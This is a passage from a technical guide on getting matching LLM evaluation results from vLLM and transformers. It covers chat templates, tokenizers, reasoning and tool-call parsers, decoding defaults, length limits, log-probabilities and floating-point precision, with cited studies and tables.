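A model's makers can change its chat template without changing the weights. vLLM reads the template from the tokenizer's configuration, so the evaluator should fix `--tokenizer-revision` as well as `--revision`, and pass the same revision to transformers. A commit ID, which identifies one exact version of the repository, is safer than a branch name, which can move to a newer version.

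Fixing the revision doesn't control the template if the template comes from outside the repository. vLLM's `--chat-template` option replaces the repository's template with a file or a string. vLLM supplies template files for popular models, and these files also change. Browning, in *[Gemma4] Updated chat template, reasoning property*, documented an updated template for using Gemma 4 with reasoning or tools. An evaluator who uses such a file should keep a copy and load it in both engines.

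Each template is also written for message text in one of two forms, a plain string or a list of labelled parts. vLLM tries to detect the right form, converts the messages to it and logs its choice. If the detected form is wrong, setting `--chat-template-content-format` to `string` or `openai` (the list form) overrides it.

With the default `--tokenizer-mode auto`, vLLM runs Mistral's models with Mistral's own tokenizer library, mistral_common, if it is available, and otherwise with the Hugging Face tokenizer. The evaluator can set the mode to `hf` or `mistral` and choose the same tokenizer in transformers. According to vLLM's *Tool Calling*, Mistral's own format is the official one. Switching fully to the Hugging Face format also involves setting `--config-format hf` and `--load-format hf`, which determine how vLLM reads the model's configuration and weights.

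Before version 5, transformers had both a "slow" Python tokenizer and a "fast" Rust one for many models, and differences between the two caused subtle bugs. Version 5 has one tokenizer file per model and prefers the Rust code. But according to the release notes, *Transformers v5*, `AutoTokenizer` selects the backend based on the available files and installed packages. Two computers with the same version of transformers could therefore use different tokenizer code.

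Version 5 also changed `apply_chat_template`, which used to return the token IDs themselves and now returns a dictionary that contains them under `input_ids`. An old comparison script may fail or compare the wrong objects. New minor versions now come out every week, so "transformers 5" isn't a precise enough description of a set-up.

### Rendering once and comparing the token IDs

The most reliable way to remove all these differences is to build each prompt once, save its token IDs and send the same IDs to both engines. It's worth first building the prompts separately in vLLM and transformers and comparing their token IDs, because a mismatch reveals a setting the evaluator didn't know about.

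vLLM now has endpoints for each step, which vLLM's *Online Serving* lists. `/v1/chat/completions/render` turns a chat request into token IDs, and `/v1/completions/render` does the same for plain text. `/inference/v1/generate` takes token IDs and returns token IDs. Rendering needs no GPU, according to vLLM's *Renderer APIs*, so an evaluator can check every prompt before paying for one.

The command `vllm launch render` followed by the model's name starts the rendering server, and `vllm serve` with `--tokens-only` starts the engine. This script, based on the example in vLLM's *Derenderer APIs*, compares one prompt and then sends it to vLLM:

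```python
import httpx
from transformers import AutoTokenizer

# MODEL, COMMIT, messages, RENDER and ENGINE are set beforehand
request = {"model": MODEL, "messages": messages,
           "max_tokens": 2048, "temperature": 0}
rendered = httpx.post(
    f"{RENDER}/v1/chat/completions/render", json=request).json()

tokenizer = AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained(MODEL, revision=COMMIT)
hf_ids = tokenizer.apply_chat_template(
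    messages, tokenize=True, add_generation_prompt=True)["input_ids"]

assert rendered["token_ids"] == hf_ids

result = httpx.post(f"{ENGINE}/inference/v1/generate",
                    json=rendered, timeout=600).json()
```

The evaluator must include any template arguments, such as `enable_thinking`, in both the request and the call to `apply_chat_template`. Once the lists of token IDs match, the evaluator saves the IDs and passes them to `model.generate` in transformers.

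If the token lists differ, the position of the first mismatch often points to the cause. A mismatch at the second token suggests a doubled BOS token, and one slightly later suggests a difference in the system prompt or date. A mismatch in the middle of the prompt is likely to come from the layout of the worked examples, a stray space or a different tokenizer. If the mismatch is at the end, the generation prompt or the thinking setting is probably wrong.

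Comparing decoded text is a weaker check than comparing token IDs. Decoding can omit special tokens, which would hide a second BOS token, and different token IDs can sometimes decode to the same text. But the evaluator should read at least one decoded prompt per task, with special tokens visible, because both engines can receive the same wrong prompt.

The evaluator can also inspect prompts on a running server. The `/tokenize` endpoint accepts chat messages or plain text, and it adds the generation prompt to chat messages by default. On the chat endpoint, `return_prompt_text` returns the finished prompt as text, and `return_token_ids` returns its token IDs. The server can also log every prompt's token IDs if `--enable-log-requests` is on and the logging level is DEBUG.

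The two engines can give different answers to the same prompt, so the answers need a separate agreement test. A team that plans to deploy the chat endpoint should also run some questions through it in the normal way, because sending token IDs bypasses the template handling that users will depend on.

### Reasoning parsers and missing answers

Differences can also arise after the model has finished generating. A reasoning parser splits the output into two fields, `reasoning` and `content`, and a harness normally reads the answer from `content`. In vLLM, the evaluator turns the parser on with `--reasoning-parser` and the name of a parser that suits the model. vLLM supports these fields only when it runs as a server. An offline vLLM script, like a plain transformers script, gets the reasoning and the answer in one text.

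This can change the score when an answer is cut off. The vLLM parser for Qwen3 searches for the marker that closes the reasoning. If thinking is on and the marker is missing, the parser treats the output as truncated reasoning, puts all of it in `reasoning` and leaves `content` empty.

Suppose Qwen3 calculates that Janet makes 18 dollars a day but reaches the length limit while checking its work. With the parser, the harness finds no answer and marks the question wrong, but without it, a harness that takes the last number in the text may find 18 and mark the question right. The tokens are identical in both cases, so any difference in score comes from how the output is handled.

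The same rule can leave `content` empty even when the output wasn't cut off. If a model answers without any reasoning markers and the evaluator hasn't set `enable_thinking` to false, the parser treats the complete answer as unfinished reasoning. A user who had started the server with the qwen3 parser reported this symptom on vLLM's forum, in a post titled *Qwen3.5 only output reasoning and no content*. When `content` is empty, the first things to check are whether the output reached the length limit and whether it contains the closing marker.

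An evaluator's own parsing code can break too. Older Qwen3 models generate both the opening and closing reasoning markers, but from Qwen3.5 the template puts the opening marker in the prompt, so only the closing one appears in the output. Code that searches for the pair will then find nothing. vLLM has also renamed the field `reasoning_content` to `reasoning`, and a harness that reads the old field may lose the reasoning.

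The best safeguard is to save the complete output from both engines and split it with the same code. vLLM's `/derender` endpoints can also do the splitting separately, by turning saved token IDs back into a normal chat response. They need the original request and the same parser and template options as the server. If these differ, vLLM splits the text differently without raising an error, so the empty `content` fields are worth counting before anyone looks at the score.

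### Tool calls

For tool use, the server also has to write the tool descriptions into the prompt, then find the model's tool call in the output and convert it into a structured form.

vLLM needs `--enable-auto-tool-choice` and a `--tool-call-parser` that suits the model before it lets the model decide when to call a tool. For Llama 3.1, vLLM also recommends a modified version of the official template. An evaluator who follows this advice in vLLM but uses the repository's template in transformers is giving the model two different prompts.

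The request's `tool_choice` setting also matters. With "required", vLLM restricts which tokens the model can choose, so it must produce at least one tool call in a valid format. With "auto", the model normally writes freely, and its call may have errors. Success rates measured under these two settings aren't comparable. With "none", the model makes no calls, but the tool descriptions stay in the prompt unless the evaluator adds `--exclude-tools-when-tool-choice-none`.

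In *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model*, Tang and Zheng tested how often small models produce a valid call to one of the available tools. They ran nine models in Ollama on a coding task, eight times each, at temperature 1. They described the tools in three ways: in the request's `tools` field, in both that field and written instructions, and in written instructions alone. The table shows the average percentage of the model's turns that contained a valid call.

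| Model | `tools` field | Field and instructions | Instructions alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 0.5B | 0 | 35 | 34 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 38 | 58 | 74 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 23 | 82 | 84 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 59 | 89 | 91 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 60 | 80 | 92 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60 | 82 | 44 |
| Phi-3 mini | Refused | Not tested | 38 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Refused | Not tested | 100 |
| Gemma 3 270M | Refused | Not tested | 38 |

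Ollama rejected every request with a `tools` field for Phi-3 and the two Gemma models, so these models never ran. After its retries failed, the harness saved a generic error message as the model's reply. A simple analysis of the saved conversations would have given all three models a score of 0%.

The refusals came from the server, since llama.cpp accepted the same request with the same weights for Phi-3 and the smaller Gemma model. vLLM, tested on Phi-3 and the smallest Qwen model, refused the request until the researchers set the two options above. Even then, it returned no structured tool call from either model. Phi-3 answered in prose, and Qwen wrote its call in a form the chosen parser didn't recognise. SGLang accepted the request by default but returned Qwen's call as plain text.

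Written instructions helped every model that Ollama accepted, as long as the `tools` field stayed in the request. Removing the field hurt Llama 3.2, which has its own format for tool calls. The instructions listed the permitted tool names, and vaguer instructions might have helped less.

The percentages are too uncertain to rank the models. With instructions alone, the smallest Qwen model averaged 34%, with a 95% confidence interval from 9% to 59%. When Tang and Zheng pooled all its turns, the figure rose to 85%, because in one run the model repeated valid calls for 41 turns. Gemma 3 4B's 100% excludes the turns in which it gave no response, about half of the total. The refusals are much firmer evidence because they recurred on two other tasks, but that evidence covers only one version of Ollama (0.30.8).

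Forcing a valid format didn't solve the problem either. When the researchers restricted the output to valid calls, all nine models succeeded in all eight single-step trials. But in longer runs the weaker models couldn't stop calling tools, and one reached 869 turns before the researchers ended the run.

When a model scores 0% on tool use, Tang and Zheng recommend checking first whether the server refused the request or returned nothing, and then whether the server has a suitable parser. An evaluator should attribute the score to the model only after ruling out these problems. The results should also put refused requests and empty responses in their own category, separate from turns in which the model responded without calling a tool.

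## Setting the decoding parameters explicitly

Two engines that receive the same token IDs can still choose the next token by different rules. If the evaluator leaves out a decoding setting, one engine may take the value from the model's repository and the other from its own code. Setting only the temperature is therefore not enough to make the rules match, even for greedy decoding.

### What each setting does

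Temperature, T, divides every logit before the engine calculates the probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

A temperature below 1 makes the likeliest tokens even likelier, and one above 1 evens out the probabilities.

Three filters can then remove unlikely tokens, after which the engine rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 100%.

- Top-k keeps the k likeliest tokens.
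- Top-p adds up the probabilities from the likeliest token downwards and stops once the total reaches p. It removes all the tokens below that point.
- Min-p keeps a token only if its probability is at least m times that of the likeliest token, where m is the value of the setting.

The repetition penalty, θ, changes the logit of every token that has already appeared:

z_i′ = z_i / θ if z_i is positive, and z_i′ = z_i × θ if it is negative.

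Suppose a model has worked out that Janet has 9 eggs left to sell and is about to write that number again. Assume only four tokens are possible and "9" is the only one that has appeared before. Each row of the table changes one setting and leaves the temperature at 1 unless stated otherwise.

| Setting | "9" | "8" | "7" | "5" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 10.0 | 9.5 | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| No filters or penalty | 56.8% | 34.5% | 7.7% | 1.0% |
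| Temperature 0.5 | 72.1% | 26.5% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Temperature 2 | 43.8% | 34.1% | 16.1% | 5.9% |
| Top-k of 2 | 62.2% | 37.8% | 0 | 0 |
| Top-p of 0.95 | 57.4% | 34.8% | 7.8% | 0 |
| Min-p of 0.2 | 62.2% | 37.8% | 0 | 0 |
| Repetition penalty of 1.1 | 34.6% | 52.1% | 11.6% | 1.6% |

Only the penalty changes which token has the highest logit. It lowers the logit of "9" from 10.0 to 9.09, below the 9.5 of "8", so greedy decoding would write the wrong number. The temperature and the three filters never change how the tokens rank, so they have no effect on greedy decoding.

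The strength of the penalty depends on the size of the logits. Adding 10 to all four logits would not change the unpenalised probabilities, but the penalty would then lower the logit of "9" by 1.82 instead of 0.91. A penalty of 1.1 can therefore affect one model much more than another.

According to vLLM, its repetition penalty applies to tokens that have appeared in either the prompt or the generated text. Transformers does the same by default for models of this kind. Adding worked examples to a prompt therefore changes which tokens are penalized. The penalty is the same however often a token has appeared. vLLM also has presence and frequency penalties, which are based only on the generated text and are off by default.

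### The order of the steps

The order matters because each step works on the result of the one before. vLLM applies the penalties first. For a greedy request, it then picks the highest-scoring token. For a sampled request, it applies the temperature, then min-p, then top-k and top-p, and then draws a token. The sampler in vLLM's older V0 engine also applied penalties first, then temperature, then top-k and top-p.

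Transformers uses the same order, except that min-p comes after top-k and top-p. This can change the result, as it does in the example above with a top-p of 0.92 and a min-p of 0.1. In transformers, "9" and "8" together reach only 91.3%, so top-p also keeps "7", and so does min-p. In vLLM, min-p first removes "5", which raises the combined share of "9" and "8" to 92.2%, so top-p then removes "7". "7" would therefore come up in about 8% of draws in transformers and never in vLLM. Setting min-p to 0 in both engines avoids the problem.

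Other engines can differ more. According to its documentation, *Sampling parameters*, mistral.rs applies the penalties last, after the filters. With a top-k of 1 and a penalty of 1.1, that order would leave only "9" in the example, while vLLM's order would leave only "8".

The two engines also use different settings for greedy decoding, `do_sample=False` in transformers and `temperature=0` in vLLM. In transformers, combining `do_sample=True` with a temperature of 0 raises an error. In vLLM, a tiny positive temperature isn't a safe substitute for 0, because the engine raises very small values to a minimum of 0.01 to avoid numerical errors. At 0.01 it still samples, so it can pick either of two tokens with almost equal logits.

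### Where missing values come from

An explicit value in the call or request normally takes priority. The values of any settings left out depend on how the evaluator calls the engine.

| How the evaluator calls the engine | Source of the missing values |
|---|---|
| `model.generate()` in transformers | The model's generation config, then the library's defaults |
| A request to `vllm serve` | The model's generation config, then vLLM's defaults |
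| `LLM.generate()` without sampling parameters | The model's generation config, then vLLM's defaults |
| `LLM.generate()` with a `SamplingParams` object | vLLM's defaults only |

The last row is easy to get wrong because `SamplingParams(temperature=0.6)` replaces all of the model's recommended values, not just the temperature. The other settings take vLLM's own defaults, which are no filters, no penalty and a limit of 16 new tokens. To keep the recommended values, a script can start from `llm.get_default_sampling_params()` and change individual settings, as in vLLM's *Offline Inference With Default Generation Config*.

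That example dates from when vLLM ignored the model's generation config unless the script included `generation_config="auto"`. Version 0.8.0, released in March 2025, made the model's config the default, which the release notes list as a breaking change. The same `vllm serve` command with the same requests can therefore produce different scores before and after that version. The current server documentation still lists the model's config as the default.

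Starting the server with `--generation-config vllm` restores vLLM's own sampling defaults. The flag also accepts the path of a folder containing a different config. The `--override-generation-config` option changes individual values for the whole server. According to vLLM, these values are merged with the model's config by default, but if `--generation-config vllm` is also set, the server uses only the values in the override.

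A model's generation config also contains the `do_sample` switch, which determines whether transformers samples. If the file doesn't turn it on, `model.generate()` decodes greedily. vLLM has no such switch and samples unless the temperature is 0. If the evaluator sets no decoding parameters, a base model with a nearly empty config can therefore run greedily in transformers and at temperature 1 in vLLM.

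Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026), in *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference Backend*, the study of default settings described earlier, list the values that each framework used when the evaluator supplied none. These are the values for Qwen2.5 1.5B:

| Setting | transformers | vLLM, plain `SamplingParams()` | Ollama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
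| Top-p | 0.8 | 1.0 (off) | 0.9 |
| Top-k | 20 | Off | 40 |
| Repetition penalty | 1.1 | 1.0 (off) | 1.1 |
| Limit on new tokens | 20 | 16 | None |

No setting has the same value in all three columns. The paper attributes the values in the middle column to vLLM ignoring the model's generation config. A plain `SamplingParams()` object does ignore it, but the server in the same version, 0.8.5, would have applied the model's temperature, filters and penalty.

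Defaults can differ even within one library. Masoudian and colleagues compared calling transformers directly with calling it through its `pipeline` function. The scores matched under greedy decoding, but with default settings they differed significantly in 19 of 33 comparisons. The researchers attribute this to differing defaults, although their paper lists the same values for both methods. A likely explanation is that `pipeline` has its own text-generation defaults, including a temperature of 0.7 and a limit of 256 new tokens, which don't appear in the model's config.

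### When the temperature does nothing

In March 2025, a user reported that the temperature setting had stopped working after an upgrade to vLLM 0.8 (SorenNumind, 2025, *Temperature is ignored in vLLM 0.8.0/0.8.1*). The user sent ten random letters and digits to Qwen2.5-VL 7B, a model that handles images and text, at a temperature of 10. In version 0.7.3, the model produced gibberish up to the length limit, as expected at such a high temperature. In versions 0.8.0 and 0.8.1, it always replied sensibly that the characters didn't seem to mean anything.

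One maintainer saw the same behaviour with Qwen2.5-VL but not with Llama or the text-only Qwen2.5 7B. Another couldn't reproduce it in an offline script, where a temperature of 10 gave gibberish as expected. The cause was the model's generation config, which sets top-k to 1 and top-p to 0.001. The server began applying these values in version 0.8.0, but the offline script replaced them by passing a `SamplingParams` object.

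A top-k of 1 leaves only one token to sample from, whatever the temperature. The output was therefore effectively greedy, even though the server accepted the temperature in the request. SorenNumind confirmed that restarting the server with `--generation-config vllm` fixed the problem. Sending explicit top-k and top-p values with each request would also work.

This fault is likely to appear as a lack of variation. If an evaluator samples five answers to each question to measure how much the score varies, and all five are always identical, the standard deviation is zero and the model seems consistent. vLLM rejects a request for several answers at temperature 0, but it can't detect this fault because the temperature is positive. A quick comparison of a few repeated answers before the full run can reveal it.

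### A penalty in a greedy run

The generation config can also affect greedy decoding, through the repetition penalty. Masoudian and colleagues compared vLLM with transformers under greedy decoding on three small models. The table shows the average absolute gap between the two over 14 metrics, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and how many of the 11 metrics tested for significance differed significantly. The penalties are the defaults listed in the paper.

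| Model | Penalty in transformers | Penalty in vLLM | Average gap | Metrics that differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.001 | 0 of 11 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.000 | 0 of 11 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.025 | 10 of 11 |

The paper attributes the Qwen result to vLLM's kernels, the low-level GPU programs that do the arithmetic, which round differently from those in transformers. The repetition penalty is a more likely cause of much of that result. The paper lists its greedy settings as a temperature of 0, `do_sample=False`, a seed and a length limit. It doesn't mention a penalty. In transformers, `do_sample=False` turns off the temperature and the filters but not the repetition penalty. If the researchers left the penalty unset, Qwen ran with a penalty of 1.1 in transformers and none in vLLM.

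This would explain why only Qwen was affected. All three models ran on vLLM's kernels, and the two with matching penalties gave almost the same scores in both engines. The Ollama results also support this explanation. For Llama and Gemma, Ollama's scores were further from those of transformers than vLLM's were, as one would expect given its different code and converted weights. For Qwen, Ollama's default penalty of 1.1 matches the one in transformers, and its average gap was only 0.011, less than half of vLLM's.

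A smaller example comes from the vLLM forum post *Transformers `do_sample=False` vs SamplingParms `temperature=0` gives different results*. A user asked the same Qwen model "How are you?" in both engines, using the 32-bit format FP32, with the penalty set to 1.0 in vLLM and left unset in transformers. Both answers began by explaining that an AI language model doesn't have feelings, but vLLM's answer read "feelings, but" where the transformers answer read "feelings or emotions".

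The outputs therefore first differ where vLLM produced a comma and transformers produced a word. The answer already contained a comma, so a penalty would have made a second one less likely. One short answer can't prove the cause, but a rounding difference is less likely in FP32 than in a 16-bit format. The forum reply, apparently from a bot, described the mismatch as expected and attributed it to kernels, batching and numerical precision. It also recommended matching all the sampling parameters, but didn't mention that the script hadn't done so.

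The penalty probably doesn't fully explain the benchmark results. Masoudian and colleagues also ran the models with sampling and a penalty of 1.1 in every framework. The average effect size for Qwen in vLLM fell from 0.38 to 0.20 (0 means no consistent direction of change), but eight of the 11 metrics still differed significantly. This test doesn't isolate the penalty, because it also introduced sampling and used five answers per question instead of one. Rounding, a mismatch in number format, or both may account for the remaining differences, since the paper describes the runs as FP16 in one place and BF16 in another.

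If repeating the greedy comparison with `repetition_penalty=1.0` in both engines removes the gap, the penalty caused it. If most of the gap remains, the kernels are the better explanation. An evaluator who sees a greedy gap for one model but not others should run this test before investigating the arithmetic.

### Setting both engines alike

The safest approach is to write every value out, including those that turn a feature off. This example uses sampling:

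```python
from vllm import SamplingParams

# llm, model, prompts and inputs are set beforehand
settings = {"temperature": 0.6, "top_p": 0.95, "top_k": 20,
            "min_p": 0.0, "repetition_penalty": 1.0}

# vLLM, offline
params = SamplingParams(**settings, max_tokens=32768)
vllm_outputs = llm.generate(prompts, params)

# transformers
hf_output = model.generate(**inputs, **settings,
                           do_sample=True, max_new_tokens=32768)
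```

For greedy decoding, vLLM needs `temperature=0` and transformers needs `do_sample=False`. Both also need `repetition_penalty=1.0` and the same length limit. Setting top-k to 0 turns it off in both engines. vLLM also accepts −1, but transformers doesn't. Leaving top-k unset doesn't turn it off in the version of transformers that Masoudian and colleagues used, where it defaults to 50.

OpenAI's API has no top-k, min-p or repetition penalty, so requests sent to a vLLM server with the OpenAI Python client put these settings in `extra_body`, according to vLLM. A harness written for commercial models may have no way to send them, in which case the server uses the model's config without the evaluator noticing. The evaluator can instead set the values for the whole server with `--override-generation-config`.

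The evaluator should also check which values the engine used. With `--enable-log-requests` on and the logging level at INFO, the vLLM server logs the parameters of each request. It also prints a warning when the model's config has replaced vLLM's defaults. In transformers, printing `model.generation_config` before the run shows the values that will apply to any parameters the evaluator hasn't set.

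### Length limits

The limits of 16 and 20 tokens in the table of defaults are far too short for a worked solution, but they are easy to notice because almost every answer breaks off. A limit that cuts off only the longest answers is harder to notice. The questions that need the longest reasoning are often the hardest, so a slightly lower limit in one engine looks like a small loss of ability on hard problems.

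If the generation config in the model's repository contains `max_new_tokens`, vLLM applies it as a maximum for every request to the server. This is an exception to the rule that values in a request take priority. For example, a copy of the *generation config* for Olmo 3, a family of open models, on Hugging Face sets `max_new_tokens` to 32,768. If an evaluator asks for 65,536 tokens, vLLM will stop at 32,768, while transformers will allow the full 65,536. Starting the server with a larger `max_new_tokens` in `--override-generation-config` raises the maximum.

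The context length also limits how long an answer can be, because the prompt and the answer have to fit into it together. vLLM takes the context length from the model's configuration unless the evaluator sets `--max-model-len`. With `--max-model-len auto`, vLLM uses the model's full context length if it fits in GPU memory, and otherwise the longest that does. The same command can then allow long answers on one GPU and cut them off on another, which the evaluator can avoid by setting a fixed number.

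Reasoning models can use up any output limit without answering. In another post on vLLM's forum, a user describes Qwen3.5 9B entering long reasoning loops on pages full of data, using all its output tokens and never writing the answer. The user tried to cap the reasoning with `thinking_token_budget`, but version 0.18.0 had no such field in `SamplingParams`, and passing it through `extra_args` did nothing. vLLM's built-in sampling code doesn't read `extra_args`, so a setting misplaced there causes no error.

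`thinking_token_budget` is now a regular field in vLLM. A separate setting, `repetition_detection`, which is off by default, ends an answer early when a pattern of tokens keeps repeating. Both can save a lot of computing time, but they also change the test. With a reasoning budget, a model may give an answer it would otherwise never have reached, while repetition detection can stop a model that would have escaped from a loop. If an evaluator uses either setting in vLLM, the comparison with transformers is fair only if the transformers run has an equivalent rule.

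The vLLM server returns a `finish_reason` for each answer, which is "length" if the answer hit a limit and "stop" if it ended normally. In transformers, the evaluator can identify cut-off answers by checking whether they reached the limit on new tokens without ending in a stop token. The share of cut-off answers belongs next to the score. If that share differs between the engines or exceeds about one percent, raising the limit and rerunning the affected questions will show how much of the score gap comes from truncation.

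### Stop tokens and stop strings

A model may have more than one token that ends an answer. The Olmo 3 config lists two, 100265 and 100257. Many chat models use one token to end a turn and another to end a document. If an engine stops at only one of them, the model can finish its answer, produce the other token and keep generating, perhaps writing the user's next question. The answers then run to the length limit, and a harness that takes the last number in the text may pick one generated after the answer ended.

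Both engines read the list of end tokens from the generation config, and vLLM adds any extra ones to the request's own stop tokens. The description of `--generation-config vllm` says that this option stops vLLM from loading a generation config, so evaluators who use it should check that answers still end where they should. Passing the full list as `stop_token_ids` in vLLM and `eos_token_id` in transformers ensures that both engines use it. `ignore_eos` makes vLLM continue past the end token, which is useful for speed tests, but it should be off in an evaluation.

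Stop strings also need checking, because vLLM removes the stop string from the returned text unless `include_stop_str_in_output` is on, while transformers leaves it in. If the harness searches for an answer that includes the stop string, or requires the text to end just before it, the same tokens can be scored as correct with one engine and wrong with the other.

### Log-probabilities in multiple-choice tests

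When a harness scores a multiple-choice test by the log-probabilities of the options, the result depends on whether the engine calculates those log-probabilities before or after applying the decoding settings.

By default, vLLM returns raw log-probabilities, computed before it applies penalties, temperature and filters. The server option `--logprobs-mode processed_logprobs` returns log-probabilities computed after these steps. The modes `raw_logits` and `processed_logits` return the logits instead. According to a comment in vLLM's code, the older V0 engine used the processed values, so upgrading from V0 can change the log-probabilities even if the model's calculations stay the same.

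In the earlier example, the raw log-probabilities of "9" and "8" are −0.57 and −1.07. At a temperature of 0.5, the processed values are −0.33 and −1.33. The order is the same, but a measure of the model's confidence would be different. With a top-k of 2, the processed values of "7" and "5" are both minus infinity, so the harness can no longer rank them. A repetition penalty can change the order, and it affects the processed values even for greedy requests, where the temperature and filters don't.

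In the thread *Numerical Difference between vLLM logprobs and huggingface logprobs*, a user who compared the two engines reported values of minus infinity and vLLM log-probabilities that were often far from those in transformers. The thread doesn't establish the cause. The script used a temperature of 0.7, so one possibility to rule out before attributing the differences to arithmetic is that it compared processed values with raw ones.

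Transformers can also return both processed scores and raw logits. `output_scores=True` returns the processed scores at each step, as Hugging Face's *generation utils* explains, and `output_logits=True` returns the raw logits. The evaluator has to apply the log-softmax function to either one to get log-probabilities. The raw logits are the right counterpart to vLLM's default raw mode. vLLM should also stay in that mode for comparisons with multiple-choice scores from EleutherAI's harness in transformers, because the harness calculates them from the model's forward pass without decoding settings.

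vLLM also limits how many log-probabilities it returns for each position, by default to the 20 likeliest tokens. An unlikely option can be missing from the list, and a harness may treat it as impossible or fail. In an offline script, `logprob_token_ids` requests the values for particular tokens, such as the letters A to D, and accepts up to 128 of them.

### One setting for all models, or each maker's own

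An evaluator comparing several models has to decide whether to use the same decoding settings for all of them or the settings each model's developers recommend. The choice matters less when comparing engines, where any reasonable settings will do as long as both engines use the same ones.

Using the same decoding settings for every model prevents a developer's choice of settings from influencing the ranking, but it can still favor some models over others. A temperature of 0.7 may suit one model and make another unreliable, and the strength of a given repetition penalty depends on the size of the logits.

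Recommended settings are closer to what users will get, since transformers and the vLLM server apply them by default. They also reflect the makers' own tests. But they can give one model a repetition penalty that another lacks, as with Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, and they can be unsuitable for a particular test. For example, Qwen2.5-VL's near-greedy settings would make measuring sampling variation pointless. A sensible compromise is to follow the recommended settings but turn the repetition penalty off for arithmetic, and to say so in the results.

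Evaluators who use the same decoding settings on each engine most often choose greedy decoding. Masoudian and colleagues recommend it for comparing engines because it is the only setting without sampling noise. One answer per question is enough in principle, and random sampling can't cause a difference between two engines, so greedy decoding is the best choice for finding faults in a set-up. However, the study used small models and mostly short answers, and it didn't test mathematical reasoning, code or very long texts.

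There is a good argument against greedy decoding for reasoning models. Once an answer starts to loop, the same context tends to produce the same continuation, and there is no randomness to break the loop before the length limit. The Qwen team warns against greedy decoding for Qwen3 in thinking mode because it can make answers worse and cause endless repetition. They recommend a temperature of 0.6, a top-p of 0.95 and a top-k of 20. Olmo 3's config has the same temperature and top-p.

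Greedy decoding doesn't always hurt scores. In Pape and colleagues' GSM8K test, R1 Distill scored no higher in transformers with sampling at a temperature of 0.7 than with greedy decoding. But GSM8K problems are short, and repetition loops may matter more on tests where the model reasons for tens of thousands of tokens. Evaluators can check for loops directly by measuring the share of greedy answers that reach the length limit. If that share is close to zero, the main objection to greedy decoding doesn't apply to that model and test.

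The maker's recommended sampling settings are usually the better choice for a reasoning model's headline score, with several answers sampled per question to average out the noise. A short greedy run on a subset, with the penalty off in both engines, can still test whether the engines agree. When the aim is to reproduce a published score, the published settings take priority over both, even if they are poor.

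## Choosing the numerical precision

Two engines given the same token IDs and decoding rules can still calculate slightly different logits, because they round differently. The number format determines the size of the rounding errors, and BF16, the usual format for open-weight models, rounds coarsely. In one test of greedy decoding in BF16, a model's score on a short maths benchmark ranged from 36.7% to 53.3% when only the number of GPUs and the batch size changed. vLLM and transformers also have different rules for choosing the format, so an evaluator can change it without noticing.

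### How rounding changes an answer

A floating-point number works like scientific notation in base 2. Its exponent bits give the size of the number and its mantissa bits give the digits. With m mantissa bits, the numbers between 2^e and 2^(e+1) come in steps of

2^(e − m).

Anything between two steps has to be rounded to one of them.

| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Step between 16 and 32 | Step between 256 and 512 | Largest number |
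|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 0.125 | 2 | about 3.4 × 10^38 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 0.016 | 0.25 | 65,504 |
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 0.000002 | 0.00003 | about 3.4 × 10^38 |

Because of this rounding, the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. BF16 cannot represent 257, so 256 + 1 rounds to 256, and (256 + 1) + 1 is also 256. But 256 + (1 + 1) is 258, which BF16 can represent. FP16 gives 258 in either order. FP32 has the same problem on a much smaller scale. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the FP32 results of 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.2 and 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.1 differ in their last bits.

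When a model runs in BF16, GPU kernels usually still keep the running total of a long sum in FP32 and round it to 16 bits when they store the result. This avoids most of the rounding error within a sum, but the final rounding can magnify a tiny difference. Suppose two kernels add the same numbers in different orders and get 20.0624 and 20.0626. BF16 has no values between 20.0 and 20.125, and the halfway point is 20.0625, so the first kernel stores 20.0 and the second stores 20.125. The next layer starts from these different values, and the same thing can happen again in each of the model's dozens of layers.

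Rounding can also erase the difference between the logits of two candidate tokens. Logits of 20.02 and 20.05 both become 20.0 in BF16, which leaves the engine to break the tie. In FP16 they become 20.016 and 20.047, so the second token still ranks higher.

Yuan and colleagues recorded a near-tie of this kind in two BF16 runs of the same question. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while in the other, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, which is 0.125 in the first run and almost zero in the second. For logits between 16 and 32, this change in the difference is one BF16 step. Greedy decoding produced "know" in one answer and "have" in the other, so every later token depended on a different preceding text.

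Many such changes are harmless. If the model writes "that" instead of "the", it may well reach the same answer. But a reasoning model that writes thousands of tokens reaches many points where the top two tokens are almost equally likely, and at some of them the choice of token determines which method it tries.

### Twelve set-ups, three formats

Yuan and colleagues measured how much this affects scores. They ran four models in vLLM with greedy decoding, using BF16, FP16 and FP32. At each precision, they tested all twelve combinations of two GPU types (NVIDIA's L40S and A100), two GPU counts (two and four) and three batch sizes (8, 16 and 32). Two of the models, including the R1 Distill Qwen 7B from the engine comparison, were reasoning models and could write up to 32,768 tokens per answer. The other two could write up to 2,048.

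The table gives the standard deviation, in percentage points, of each model's score across the twelve set-ups. AIME'24 has 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, and MATH500 has 500 competition problems.

| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 9.2 | 5.7 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
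| R1 Distill Llama 8B | 4.6 | 6.0 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

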